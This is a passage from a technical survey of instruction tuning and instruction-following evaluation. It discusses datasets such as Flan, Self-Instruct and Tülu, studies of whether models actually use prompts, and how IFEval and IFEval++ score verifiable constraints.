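A test on held-out tasks is less strict if the model has trained on similar ones. Two sentences that mean the same thing entail each other, so a model trained to recognise paraphrases has had some practice at entailment. Wei and colleagues therefore excluded paraphrase data from training when they tested entailment, and excluded entailment data when they tested paraphrase. They admit that their grouping of tasks is partly subjective, since there is no accepted way to measure how similar two tasks are. Sentiment analysis, for instance, could count as a small part of reading comprehension.

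Texts can also leak from training into testing. In Super-Natural Instructions, a model might be trained to write questions about a passage and then tested on answering questions about the same passage. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues removed every training task that came from the same dataset as a test task. They could not make the same check for InstructGPT, because OpenAI had not released its training data, so the model may have already seen some of the tasks behind its score of 52.1.

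### How much guessing can explain

Even a test without leakage doesn't show how the model reached its answers. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng trained a 770-million-parameter version of Tk-Instruct on prompts with most of the task definition removed. They kept only the allowed labels for classification tasks and nothing for most other tasks. For example, a definition that asked which of two possible middle sentences made a story implausible became "Label: 1. Label: 2." On unseen tasks, models trained and tested with stripped definitions did almost as well as models that had full ones.

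In another experiment, they kept the definitions unchanged and replaced the solved example in each training prompt with one that had the right format but the wrong answer. This made almost no difference with up to 50 training records per task. With 200, the models trained on correct examples did slightly better.

These results do not show that the models could not use a definition, because the stripped prompts still contained two correct solved examples, from which a model could often work out the task. Wang and colleagues had found that a 3-billion-parameter Tk-Instruct scored 49.3 with two examples alone and 54.3 with the definition added. Kung and Peng agree that definitions help, but think the benefit comes from the list of allowed outputs.

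The value of knowing the allowed outputs is easy to underestimate. Take a test of 100 yes-or-no questions, half with each answer, and a model that knows nothing about the task. Suppose that before tuning, the model responds with "yes" or "no" to 27 of the questions and otherwise writes something else, such as another question. Half of its 27 guesses are right, so it scores 13.5%. After tuning, it responds with "yes" or "no" 97 times and scores 48.5%. The score has risen by 35 points, and all the model has learned is which words to answer with. In general:

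accuracy = (share of responses in an allowed form) × (share of those that are correct)

The figures of 27 and 97 come from Kung and Peng, who found that training on a single record per task raised the share of classification responses in an allowed form from 27% to 97%, and accuracy from 12.8% to 43%. Random guessing among the allowed labels scored 42.6%, which is below 50% because some tasks have more than two labels. By the formula, a model that only guesses would go from 11.5% to 41.3% as its format improved. That rise of 29.8 points is close to the observed 30.2, so format accounts for nearly all of the gain. With 200 records per task, the model reached 52% accuracy, about 9 points better than guessing.

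Response format can also change which model ranks higher. T0 scored 34.0% on these classification tasks and the small Tk-Instruct scored 44.3%, but only 65% of T0's responses were in an allowed form. When the researchers restricted both models to the allowed labels, T0 rose to 51.3% and Tk-Instruct to 47.1%. The same problem probably explains part of T0's poor result in the larger comparison above. A benchmark with closed tasks should therefore report the score for random guessing and the share of responses in an allowed form alongside accuracy.

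Kung and Peng also tested Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on varied instructions of the kind users write. Stripping the definitions from the test prompts lowered its classification accuracy by 3.4 points and its ROUGE-L score on free-text tasks by 9.6 points, from 44.4 to 34.8. So Alpaca did use the definitions, at least where it could not rely on a list of labels.

### Irrelevant and misleading instructions

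Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, kept the two texts of an entailment question the same and varied the instruction placed between them, writing more than 30 templates. Some templates set the right task, with wording such as "Are we justified in saying that". Others asked whether the text was sports news or whether it was grammatically correct. The rest contained only an irrelevant remark, such as one about boiling bonito flakes for too long.

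T0 and GPT-3 did about as well with the stray remarks as with proper instructions when they could learn from some solved examples. This result is not very damaging, because a stray remark is not an instruction to do something else. A person who saw two texts, a few "yes" or "no" answers and a comment about fish stock might also ignore the comment and work out the pattern.

T0++, an 11-billion-parameter version of T0 trained on more datasets, scored 78% without solved examples when a misleading prompt asked whether the text was grammatically correct, the same as with a proper entailment instruction. All the texts in this dataset are grammatical, so a model that answered the grammar question would always say "yes" and match 52.7% of the entailment labels. T0++ evidently judged entailment even though the prompt asked about grammar. It had not trained on any entailment datasets, so it must have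 learned to do this elsewhere, perhaps from other tasks that pair two passages with a yes-or-no answer.

All the models did better with proper instructions than with at least one of the two kinds of misleading question, so they did not ignore instructions altogether. Only T0++, tested without examples, had average scores that separated proper instructions from every other kind of template. Webson and Pavlick read this as a sign that more instruction tuning makes a model more sensitive to what the prompt means. GPT-3, the largest model in the study, behaved much like the smaller ones, so size alone did not seem to help.

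### Setting the instruction against the habit

The grammar question revealed that T0++ was not following the instruction, because following it would have produced different answers from judging entailment. **A test can show that a model used the instruction only when following it would produce a different output from the model's habit.** If both lead to "yes", a correct "yes" is uninformative. The same applies to constraints, since a model that usually writes three paragraphs will meet a request for three paragraphs whether or not it uses the instruction.

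*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (Farajidizaji and Raina, 2026) applied this idea to familiar closed tasks. It gave a model the same question twice, once with the usual instruction and once with an instruction to choose a wrong option, report the opposite sentiment or return twice the correct number. The failure rate covers only the questions that the model answered correctly under the usual instruction, and is the share of these for which it gave the correct answer again after being told not to. A model that cannot do the task therefore gets no credit for accidental wrong answers.

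They tested five sizes of Qwen3.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. The table shows the failure rate in per cent, averaged over three wordings of the instruction.

| Parameters | School reading questions, four options | Film reviews, positive or negative | Arithmetic problems (MultiArith) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 95.7 | 93.6 | 60.7 |
| 2 billion | 98.0 | 84.1 | 21.5 |
| 4 billion | 80.7 | 36.8 | 19.9 |
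| 9 billion | 25.1 | 49.9 | 5.2 |
| 27 billion | 4.2 | 8.6 | 17.7 |

The smallest model labelled 82% of the film reviews correctly under the usual instruction, and almost always repeated the correct label when asked for the opposite. The largest model usually followed the instruction. This supports the common reply to the earlier studies, that larger and later models behave differently. In this family, the difference seems to come from size, since the small models are as recent as the large one. Size doesn't explain every result, though, because the largest model did worse than the 9-billion-parameter one on MultiArith.

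A model that chose at random would fail on 25% of the reading questions and 50% of the film reviews, and the 9-billion-parameter model failed at almost exactly those rates. Its results on film reviews varied widely between wordings (the standard deviation was 37 points), so it probably followed some of the instructions well and others badly. Only the largest model was clearly better than chance on both tasks.

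The set-up also made the tasks harder than they would be in ordinary use. For the reading questions and film reviews, Farajidizaji and Raina switched reasoning off and took the model's choice from the probabilities of its first token. The model had to find the right answer and reject it in a single step, so the same models may well fail less often when they can reason first.

### Instructions that go against training conventions

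*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei, Miao and colleagues, 2025) looked for conflicts in a wider range of requests. People who write model answers for instruction tuning tend to follow the same conventions, such as spelling correctly, putting advice into lists and explaining their code in comments. The researchers listed such conventions and reversed them to get eight types of instruction. Experts wrote the first prompts, language models produced many more, and experts reviewed the results. The benchmark has 1,012 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese.

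An LLM judge scores the responses. At first its scores matched expert-checked scores 88% of the time, and choosing a suitable judge model and prompt for each type of instruction raised this to 98%.

Of the models from 2025 that *Inverse IFEval* tested, OpenAI's o3 at its high reasoning setting had the best overall score, with 75.7% in English and 76.5% in Chinese. The benchmark ranks models differently from IFEval, which is scored by a program. The version of Qwen3-235B without reasoning was fifth on IFEval and fifteenth on *Inverse IFEval*.

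This table compares that version with the one that reasons before it answers, on five of the eight types in English.

| Type | Example of a prompt | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately incorrect answers | Answer ten easy questions and get exactly five right | 21.9 | 58.4 |
| Unconventional formatting | Give ten pieces of fitness advice without a list or separate paragraphs | 21.7 | 57.9 |
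| Intentional flaws | Answer in three sentences with one, two and three typos | 35.7 | 56.6 |
| Code without comments | Write a database command without comments | 85.4 | 79.7 |
| Question correction | Answer a multiple-choice question whose options are all wrong | 34.8 | 5.9 |

Reasoning helped a great deal with the first three types. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it lets a model reconsider habits picked up in instruction tuning. But the version without reasoning did slightly better at leaving out comments and much better at question correction.

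Question correction does not fit well in a test of this kind. In one prompt, two workshops assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the model has to choose their total for 20 days from a list. The answer is 1,520, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519, and a good response points this out. The format implies an instruction to choose one of the options, which is also what a model does by habit, so the judge rewards the model for going against both. Spotting the error is a valuable ability, but a low score here does not mean that a model failed to follow an instruction. The scores for separate types are therefore more useful than the overall average.

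Zhang and colleagues compare their prompts, such as requests for answers with a set number of typos, to the puzzles in an IQ test, which nobody meets in daily life but which may still measure something general. The comparison is less convincing for some types of prompt, such as those asking for advice without bullet points. Many users want that, and a model that cannot do it has a practical fault.

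### Instructions that conflict with a pattern in the conversation

A model can also form a habit within a single conversation. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) had a user instruct the model to answer every question with "USA". They then inserted from one to 50 earlier turns in which the assistant appeared to answer "EU" each time, and asked a new question. The model's answer shows whether it follows the instruction ("USA") or continues the pattern ("EU"). They used the same design with four other pairs of fixed answers. In eight further conditions, the model had to write a full response, for instance in Russian after earlier responses in French.

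Across all conversation lengths, the 13 models followed the instruction in an average of 27% of trials with fixed answers and 43% of trials with full responses. Results varied widely between models. With fixed answers, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B followed the instruction 99% of the time and Qwen3 235B 1% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 49% and took 16 contrary turns to fall to 50% or below, while four models were at or below 50% after one.

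General ability did not predict these results well. With fixed answers, how often a model followed the instruction did not correlate significantly with its score on GPQA, which tests graduate-level science, or on IFBench, which tests constraints that a program can check. With full responses, the correlation with IFBench was 0.55, which narrowly missed significance with only 13 models. A good score on a constraint benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave late in a conversation that has gone wrong.

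The content of the instruction mattered too. Models kept to "I love being helpful" in 32% of trials and to "I hate being helpful" in 18%. Claude Opus 4.6 followed instructions to give the agreeable or true answer 87% of the time, but instructions to give the opposite answer only 6% of the time. Those opposite instructions conflicted with both the pattern in the conversation and the model's other training.

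Reasoning helped both models that Camassa and Shiller tested with it. With fixed answers, Hermes-4 70B rose from 2% to 68%. GPT-5.2 rose to about 64%, though the paper gives its starting point as 10% in one place and 17% in another. In some cases, Hermes-4's written reasoning resolved the conflict correctly, but the model still gave the answer from the pattern.

Those cases show that failure on such a test is harder to interpret than success. A model that answers "USA" after 50 turns of "EU" must have used the instruction. One that answers "EU" may have lost track of the instruction or taken it into account and still followed the pattern. Choosing to follow the pattern can be reasonable, since a user who has accepted "EU" 50 times without complaint might no longer want "USA". *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) studies a milder form of this problem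 by placing a single relevant sentence after an instruction that redefines a word and examining how the sentence changes the model's interpretation of the instruction.

Camassa and Shiller ran a follow-up with three models to investigate why full responses held up better than fixed answers. They first asked for a one-word classification of each question, which requires the model to read the question but produces repetitive output. Models followed the pattern about as easily as they had with "USA" and "EU". When asked to write a few sentences of facts on a set topic, whatever the question, they kept to the instruction at least as well as in the other conditions with full responses. Variety in the earlier responses seems to weaken the pattern's effect, so a test that uses only one-word answers probably underestimates how well a model will keep to an instruction in ordinary conversation.

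## Collecting instructions that resemble what users ask

Flan's academic tasks are a poor match for what OpenAI's customers mostly asked for, which was free text. This is the full breakdown of the customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues had contractors sort by use:

| Use | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Generating text | 45.6% |
| Questions without a supplied text | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
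| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarising | 4.2% |
| Classification | 3.5% |
| Questions about a supplied text | 2.6% |
| Extracting information | 1.9% |
| Other | 3.5% |

Sentiment analysis and entailment, two common tasks in the Flan collection, are both forms of classification. A developer whose customers ask for other kinds of tasks also needs other training data. People can write this data, users can supply it, or a model can generate it.

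### Academic data against OpenAI's own

Ouyang and colleagues tested how well academic data prepares a model for such prompts by training one copy of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN's data and another on about a million from T0's. InstructGPT won against the FLAN model 78% of the time, as mentioned earlier, and against the T0 model 79% of the time, each with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 4 points.

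InstructGPT had also trained on human rankings, so better instructions alone do not explain its lead. A fairer comparison is with the version of GPT-3 trained only to imitate the contractors' written answers, on about 13,000 prompts. Against this version, the FLAN model won 29.8% of comparisons and the T0 model 26.8% (each ±2 points). The paper calls both models "slightly worse" than the imitation version, which understates the gap. For these users, training on about 13,000 prompts resembling what users ask helped more than training on a million academic examples.

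The test suited OpenAI's data because its prompts came from people using earlier versions of InstructGPT, and its raters belonged to the team that had written the example answers used for training. InstructGPT still beat plain GPT-3 on prompts meant for GPT-3 and with raters who had produced no training data, but the published comparison with FLAN and T0 uses InstructGPT prompts.

Both models trained on academic data still received higher quality ratings than plain GPT-3, and did about as well as GPT-3 with a carefully chosen few-shot prompt. Ouyang and colleagues think the inputs in academic datasets lack variety, and they expect the most broadly capable model to be trained on both kinds of data.

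### Instructions from people and from logs

OpenAI began with prompts that its contractors wrote, because customers rarely sent instructions to plain GPT-3. Some were arbitrary tasks, some included several solved examples, and some were based on uses that customers had described when applying for access. Public datasets of human-written instructions include Dolly, with about 15,000 examples, and Open Assistant, with about 35,000. Writing such examples is slow and expensive. According to *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022), it takes creativity to think of new tasks and expertise to solve them, and people tend to fall back on familiar ones.

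Logged prompts show what people ask for, so nobody has to guess. OpenAI took its prompts from a web page for trying out its models, where a notice told customers that it might use their data for training. It removed prompts with long identical openings, kept at most 200 per customer, and stripped personal details from the training prompts. It also put all of each customer's prompts in the same set, either training or test, so that a model could not do well on the test because it had trained on the same customer's earlier requests.

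Such logs are private, so few outsiders can use them. Researchers have instead relied on ShareGPT, a website where people post their conversations with ChatGPT. People presumably post the conversations they find interesting, so these may not be typical. The answers also include ChatGPT's mistakes.

People and models can also share the work of judging which of two responses is better. *Scalable Data Paradigms for Steering General-Purpose Language Models* (Wang, 2025) describes HyPER, a method that sends a comparison to a person when a human judgement is likely to improve the resulting reward model, and otherwise to a language model. Reward models trained on this combination did better than those trained on human judgements alone, on model judgements alone, or on a random combination with the same amount of human work. Replacing the original judgements in existing datasets this way raised scores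 on RewardBench, a test of reward models, by 7 to 13 points.

### How Self-Instruct generates its data

Wang, Kordi and colleagues had GPT-3 write its own training data. They and their labmates first wrote 175 tasks, each with an instruction and one example. A program then repeated four steps:

1. It picked eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two that GPT-3 had written earlier, and showed them to GPT-3 as a pattern for writing new ones.
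2. GPT-3 decided whether each new instruction was a classification task, with 31 sorted instructions as a guide.
3. GPT-3 wrote examples. For most tasks it wrote an input, if the task needed one, and then the output. For classification tasks it wrote the possible labels first and then an input to fit each label.
4. The program discarded faulty and repetitive material and added the remaining tasks to the pool.

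Generating the label before the input corrects a bias in classification tasks. When GPT-3 wrote the inputs first for a task on detecting grammatical errors, it usually produced correct sentences, so nearly all the examples had the same label. If the label "ungrammatical" comes first, GPT-3 has to write a sentence with a mistake.

In the last step, a new instruction entered the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every existing instruction was below 0.7. "Write a poem about the sea" and "Write a poem about the moon" share five of their six words in order, so they score 0.83 and only one could stay. The filter compares wording, so "Compose some verse on the ocean" would pass even though it asks for much the same thing as the first. The program also removed instructions that mentioned images or graphs, outputs that merely repeated the input, and examples that gave different outputs for the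 same input.

The process produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. About 22% of the instructions were classification tasks, still far more than the 3.5% among requests from OpenAI's customers. One of the researchers checked 200 examples and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were correct. The instruction, input and output were all valid in 54% of the examples.

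### Results on academic and user-style tasks

Despite these errors, GPT-3 improved greatly when Wang, Kordi and colleagues trained it on the data. They tested it on the held-out tasks of Super-Natural Instructions and on 252 new instructions in areas such as email, social media and programming. The people who wrote the new instructions also rated the responses. This table combines the paper's ROUGE-L scores with the counts of ratings in Wang's thesis.

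| Training data for GPT-3 | ROUGE-L, academic tasks | Satisfying, of 252 | Satisfying or acceptable, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 | 0 | 1 |
| T0's data | 37.9 | 44 | 75 |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 49.5 | 74 | 104 |
| Self-Instruct and Super-Natural Instructions | 51.6 | 83 | 137 |
| Self-Instruct | 39.9 | 112 | 161 |
| OpenAI's data (early InstructGPT) | 40.8 | 128 | 173 |

GPT-3 had scored 45.0 on the academic tasks when its prompts included two solved examples. Here it received only the task definition, and it usually wrote irrelevant, repetitive text without stopping.

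Academic data again helped on user-style requests, raising the number of satisfying responses from 0 to 74. But adding it to the Self-Instruct data raised the academic ROUGE-L score by almost 12 points and lowered the number of satisfying responses from 112 to 83, so a developer who looked only at ROUGE-L would have chosen the model that did worse on user-style requests.

The kind of data mattered more than the amount. When GPT-3 was trained on only the 175 hand-written tasks, 31.0% of its responses were satisfying, slightly more than the 29.4% it reached with 50,000 examples from Super-Natural Instructions. People from the same laboratory wrote both the 175 tasks and the test, so the two were probably similar in style. Adding generated instructions raised the share to 44.4%, but it hardly improved after about 16,000 instructions. Replacing all the outputs with answers from a later InstructGPT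 model raised it to 54.4%, so at that point better answers helped more than additional instructions.

Self-Instruct works best for requests that are common in the model's pretraining text, and it can amplify the model's social biases. It can also be slow. *REFINE-AF* (2025) started from the same 175 tasks with open models of 7 and 13 billion parameters and needed about 20 days to generate 15,000 instructions.

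*Self-Instruct* relies on the model for the answers, which were its weakest part. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (2023) instead uses passages from web pages as the answers and trains a model to write an instruction for each, much like Flan's input inversion. A passage on repotting a fern might get the instruction "How do I repot a fern?" The passages do not depend on the model's knowledge, but some are not good responses to the new instructions, so a further step selects the best pairs.

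### No dataset wins on every skill

In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) compared twelve datasets by training the same base model on each. They also tried two mixtures, one of human-written datasets and one that added three datasets with responses from OpenAI's models. They called the models trained on the larger mixture Tülu.

The table shows results for the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, an open model from Meta. The last column shows results on AlpacaEval, a test in which GPT-4 compared the model's responses to 805 user-style prompts with those of a late InstructGPT model.

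| Training data | MMLU | School maths | Questions in 11 languages | Coding | Wins judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3 | 14.5 | 43.2 | 28.6 | – |
| Flan 2022 (sample) | 50.6 | 20.0 | 47.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 |
| Chain of thought | 44.2 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 23.7 | 6.0 |
| Open Assistant | 43.3 | 15.0 | 33.4 | 31.9 | 58.1 |
| Self-Instruct | 30.4 | 11.0 | 41.3 | 12.5 | 5.0 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 46.9 | 16.5 | 23.5 | 36.6 | 63.1 |
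| ShareGPT | 49.3 | 27.0 | 30.5 | 34.1 | 70.5 |
| Human-written mixture | 50.2 | 38.5 | 47.0 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Tülu mixture | 49.3 | 40.5 | 45.6 | 35.9 | 56.5 |

Flan data gave the best MMLU score of all the datasets and the worst win rate. ShareGPT gave the best win rate but lowered the model's score on questions in other languages by almost 13 points, presumably because its conversations are mostly in English. The Tülu mixture had the highest average, although a single dataset scored higher on four of the six tests in the study.

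The win rates partly reflect how much each model writes. They correlated at 0.96 with the average number of distinct tokens in a response. Answers average 31 tokens in the Flan sample and 358 in ShareGPT, so a Flan-trained model may lose because its answers are short, even when they are correct. This may also be why the Self-Instruct data, whose answers average 29 tokens, did barely better here than academic data, although it did much better with human raters in 2022.

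Wang, Ivison and colleagues checked GPT-4's judgements by asking 18 researchers and students to rate responses to 332 prompts. The raters found 72.3% of responses acceptable from a 65-billion-parameter model trained on the human-written mixture, compared with 68.7% from the 7-billion-parameter Tülu. GPT-4 had ranked Tülu higher, with a win rate of 48.6% against 43.4% for the larger model. The data from OpenAI's models did help, though. The 65-billion-parameter Tülu gave acceptable responses 79.8% of the time. Raters preferred its responses to those of the 65-billion-parameter model trained on human-written data in 50.0% of comparisons, and preferred the other model's in 20.1%.

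### Mixing academic, chat and code data

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Instruction Mixing for Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, tested every combination of three sources, with 20,000 examples from each. The sources were P3 for academic tasks, Alpaca for general requests and CodeAlpaca for programming. GPT-4 scored the models' chat responses on eight skills. These are the main results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2:

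| Training data | Academic benchmarks | Coding | Chat skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6 | 13.7 | – |
| P3 | 58.2 | 4.6 | 45.8 |
| Alpaca | 56.9 | 13.5 | 60.6 |
| CodeAlpaca | 56.2 | 16.2 | 57.4 |
| Alpaca and P3 | 56.9 | 13.8 | 58.2 |
| Alpaca and CodeAlpaca | 56.1 | 17.5 | 61.2 |
| All three | 57.1 | 16.0 | 59.6 |

Training on P3 alone gave the best benchmark average and by far the worst chat score. The scores for individual skills show why. The P3 model nearly matched the Alpaca model on logical correctness (47.2 against 47.6) but scored far lower on completeness (29.0 against 48.0). Its answers were about as sound but left out much of what the judge wanted. A simple preference for longer answers does not explain the whole gap, since the P3 model also scored lower on conciseness (68.6 against 81.6).

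Adding P3 to Alpaca lowered the chat score by 2.4 points and left the benchmark average unchanged. Code data raised it slightly, and the 13-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. A developer building a chat assistant would therefore have little reason to add P3, although one who also needs short, exact answers might accept the lower chat score.

### Copying a stronger chatbot

Both studies used responses from stronger models. Such responses are cheap to collect and usually better than what a base model writes. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) examined what models learn from them by training open models on ChatGPT conversations, mostly from ShareGPT. Crowdworkers compared the trained models' responses with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts and judged about 70% to be as good or better.

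On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the same training lowered the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA's score from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%. The model had mainly picked up ChatGPT's style. On prompts that ChatGPT answered with a list, plain LLaMA also gave a list 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitator did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second response from ChatGPT. One imitator, asked about two methods of reinforcement learning, wrote an introduction, a list of differences and a summary, but the content was wrong throughout. Crowdworkers without expertise can easily miss such errors, and GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as theirs.

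Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 factual questions and answers modelled on the test, and training LLaMA on them raised its score from 20% to 27%.

Gudibande and colleagues report that broad imitation improved none of the benchmarks they tried, whereas training on ShareGPT raised MMLU by 7 points in the Tülu comparison. Differences in the prompts explain much of the disagreement. Gudibande and colleagues put five solved examples in each MMLU prompt, while the Tülu table above uses none. When Wang, Ivison and colleagues also used five, the gain shrank to 1.3 points, so most of the 7-point gain probably came from learning how to answer. However, their school maths score rose from 14.5 to 27.0 even though the prompts included solved examples both before and after training. Imitation can evidently improve more than style, and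 Wang, Ivison and colleagues argue that it could do so more widely if the data covered enough skills.

### Selecting a smaller set

Because generated datasets contain many errors and near-repeats, researchers have looked for ways to keep only the useful examples. Recent methods select for a consistent style, for the amount of new information or for the difficulty of the instruction. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, select examples that help a model with other, related instructions. They start from a measure called instruction-following difficulty:

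difficulty = perplexity of the response given the instruction / perplexity of the response alone

Perplexity is lower when a model finds a text more predictable. If adding the instruction halves the perplexity of the response, the difficulty is 0.5; if it makes no difference, the difficulty is 1. To rate an example, such as a letter of apology, the method places it before a related request and measures how far the difficulty of that request falls. A drop from 0.8 to 0.6 gives a score of 0.2. The method averages these scores over five related requests, giving more weight to the less similar ones, then keeps the top 10% of examples and skips near-duplicates.

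Han and Huang trained two models on selected 10% subsets of two generated datasets, GPT4-Alpaca and WizardLM. An LLM judge compared each model's responses with those of the same model trained on the full dataset. In the table, a lead of 21.5 means that wins exceeded losses by 21.5% of the prompts. The last two columns show scores on IFEval, which uses programs to check constraints such as length and required words.

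| Model and data | Lead of selected tenth with the judge | IFEval, selected tenth | IFEval, full data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GPT4-Alpaca | 21.5 | 42.4 | 48.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, WizardLM | 16.9 | 51.2 | about 53 |
| Mistral 7B, GPT4-Alpaca | 26.1 | 38.4 | 41.7 |
| Mistral 7B, WizardLM | 30.8 | 48.4 | 50.9 |

The judge preferred models trained on the smaller set every time, and those models also scored higher on most knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. On IFEval, training on the full data gave higher scores every time, and it also beat the four other selection methods that Han and Huang tried. A developer who chose training data by a judge's preferences alone would have ended up with a model that satisfied fewer constraints.

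Han and Huang conclude that following instructions depends more on how much the data covers than on its quality, but their experiment leaves other explanations open. Every model was trained for three passes over its data, so those trained on the full data got about ten times as much training as those trained on a selected tenth. The IFEval comparison also doesn't include a model trained on a randomly chosen tenth, which would show how much of the loss comes from having less data and how much from how the methods select it.

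## Writing tests with constraints that a program can check

IFEval is the best-known test built from constraints that a program can check. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, designed it to avoid relying on human raters, who are slow and expensive, or on LLM judges, which can be wrong. Both have trouble with an instruction such as "write with a funny tone", because there is no agreed standard for what counts as funny. "Write at least 25 sentences" is much less ambiguous, and a short program can count the sentences.

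### How Google built IFEval

Zhou and colleagues at Google began with 25 types of constraint that they considered easy to verify or common in real applications, and sorted them into nine groups.

| Group | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 4 | Use a given word a set number of times |
| Language | 1 | Write the whole response in a given language |
| Length | 4 | Answer in at most a set number of words |
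| Detectable content | 2 | Add a postscript |
| Detectable format | 6 | Give a set number of bullet points |
| Combination | 2 | Repeat the request word for word before answering it |
| Letter case | 3 | Write only in capitals |
| Start and end | 2 | Finish with an exact phrase |
| Punctuation | 1 | Use no commas |

Most types have blanks for details such as the number of words or the required phrase, much like Flan's templates. The researchers turned them into prompts in four steps:

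1. They attached one to three randomly chosen constraints to the end of a base prompt, such as "write an essay".
2. They used a language model with a few-shot prompt to find combinations that made no sense, and removed them.
3. They used a language model again to rephrase each remaining prompt.
4. They checked and edited the rephrased prompts by hand, one at a time.

The second step is necessary because randomly combined constraints can conflict, as when one requires five paragraphs and another requires fewer than 20 words. Rephrasing helps because, if every prompt worded a constraint the same way, a model might score well only because it had learned to respond to that wording.

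The finished benchmark has 541 prompts. According to *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026), 305 of them have one constraint, 179 have two and 57 have three, which makes 834 constraints in total.

The manual check missed some mistakes. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran an automatic checker over the prompts and found that many of the flagged prompts were flawed or ambiguous. They corrected these before testing any models.

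Other prompts are sound but test very little. In one, the model must say who built the first artificial ice rink, giving a name, a place and a year, in no more than 487 words. The sample response consists of those three facts, and a model that ignored the limit would almost certainly have met it too. A minimum of 300 words would have been a better test.

### Four scores for the same responses

IFEval reports accuracy by prompt and by instruction, its term for a constraint. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts for which the response meets every constraint. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of all constraints that the responses meet. If a model meets the only constraint in one prompt and two of the three in another, its prompt-level accuracy is 1/2, or 50%, and its instruction-level accuracy is 3/4, or 75%.

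Each of these comes in a strict and a loose version. Strict scoring checks the response exactly as the model wrote it. Loose scoring also checks altered copies, to allow for habits that a reader would forgive, such as bold type or an opening line like "Sure, here it is:". A program makes these copies by removing the asterisks that mark bold and italic text, the first line, the last line, or any combination of the three, which gives eight versions including the original. The response passes if any version does.

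Two responses show how each method can go wrong. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a user wants an email that ends with "P.S. I do like the cake", and the model ends it with "P.S. \*\*I do like the cake\*\*", where the asterisks produce bold type. In an invented second case, a user wants a summary of the café review in at most 20 words, and the model writes three lines:

- The critic found the soup cold and the waiter forgetful.
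- The bread was the best in town.
- The critic does not plan to return.

This is what the verifiers find in each version:

| Version | Does the email end with the exact phrase? | Words in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | No | 24 |
| Without asterisks | Yes | 24 |
| Without the first line | No | 14 |
| Without the last line | No | 17 |
| Without the first and last lines | No | 7 |
| Without asterisks or the first line | Yes | 14 |
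| Without asterisks or the last line | No | 17 |
| Without asterisks, first line or last line | No | 7 |

Both responses fail under strict scoring. The email's failure is a false negative, since most people would agree that it ends as requested. Loose scoring corrects that mistake but also passes the summary, which is a false positive. The summary is four words too long, and it gets under the limit only because the program deletes a line that the user would have read.

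False positives of this kind mostly affect constraints that set a maximum or forbid something, because deleting text can bring a response under a limit or remove a forbidden comma but can't help it reach a minimum length. Zhou and colleagues recommend the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

Their first results, from 2023, show how much the choice of score matters:

| Score (%) | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 S |
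|---|---|---|
| By prompt, strict | 76.9 | 43.1 |
| By prompt, loose | 79.3 | 47.0 |
| By instruction, strict | 83.6 | 55.8 |
| By instruction, loose | 85.4 | 59.1 |

GPT-4's IFEval result ranges from 76.9% to 85.4%, depending on which score is used. Loose scoring passed 13 more of GPT-4's 541 responses than strict scoring did, and 21 more of those from PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model. The paper does not report how many of these additional passes were false positives. Published IFEval results are comparable only if they use the same score.

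### Saturation, and a test of consistency

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. IFEval reached this point within about two years. By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80%. Among the 46 models that Dong and colleagues tested, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored highest at 95.9%, failing about 22 prompts.

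Dong and colleagues suspected that such scores hide inconsistency. In a pilot study, they varied the word limit in 48 prompts from 50 to 800, in steps of ten. For Qwen3-8B, changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many responses fail.

IFEval++ adds nine variants to each of IFEval's 541 prompts. Three variants reword the prompt, and three add an extra constraint that does not affect the score. The last three change the original constraint, or change the task if the constraint has no adjustable details. For example, a request for a blog post of at least 400 words might become a request for around 450. A model gets credit for a prompt only if it passes all ten versions. GPT-5 did so for 78.4% of the prompts. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for 27.9%, compared with its score of 61.6% on IFEval.

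The drop is less dramatic than it looks, because a model that sometimes fails will score lower when it must pass ten times. If GPT-5 failed each version independently 4.1% of the time, it would pass all ten about 66% of the time (0.959¹⁰). Its actual score of 78.4% suggests that its failures cluster on certain prompts. Still, a model with a near-perfect score may fail when a user slightly changes a request.

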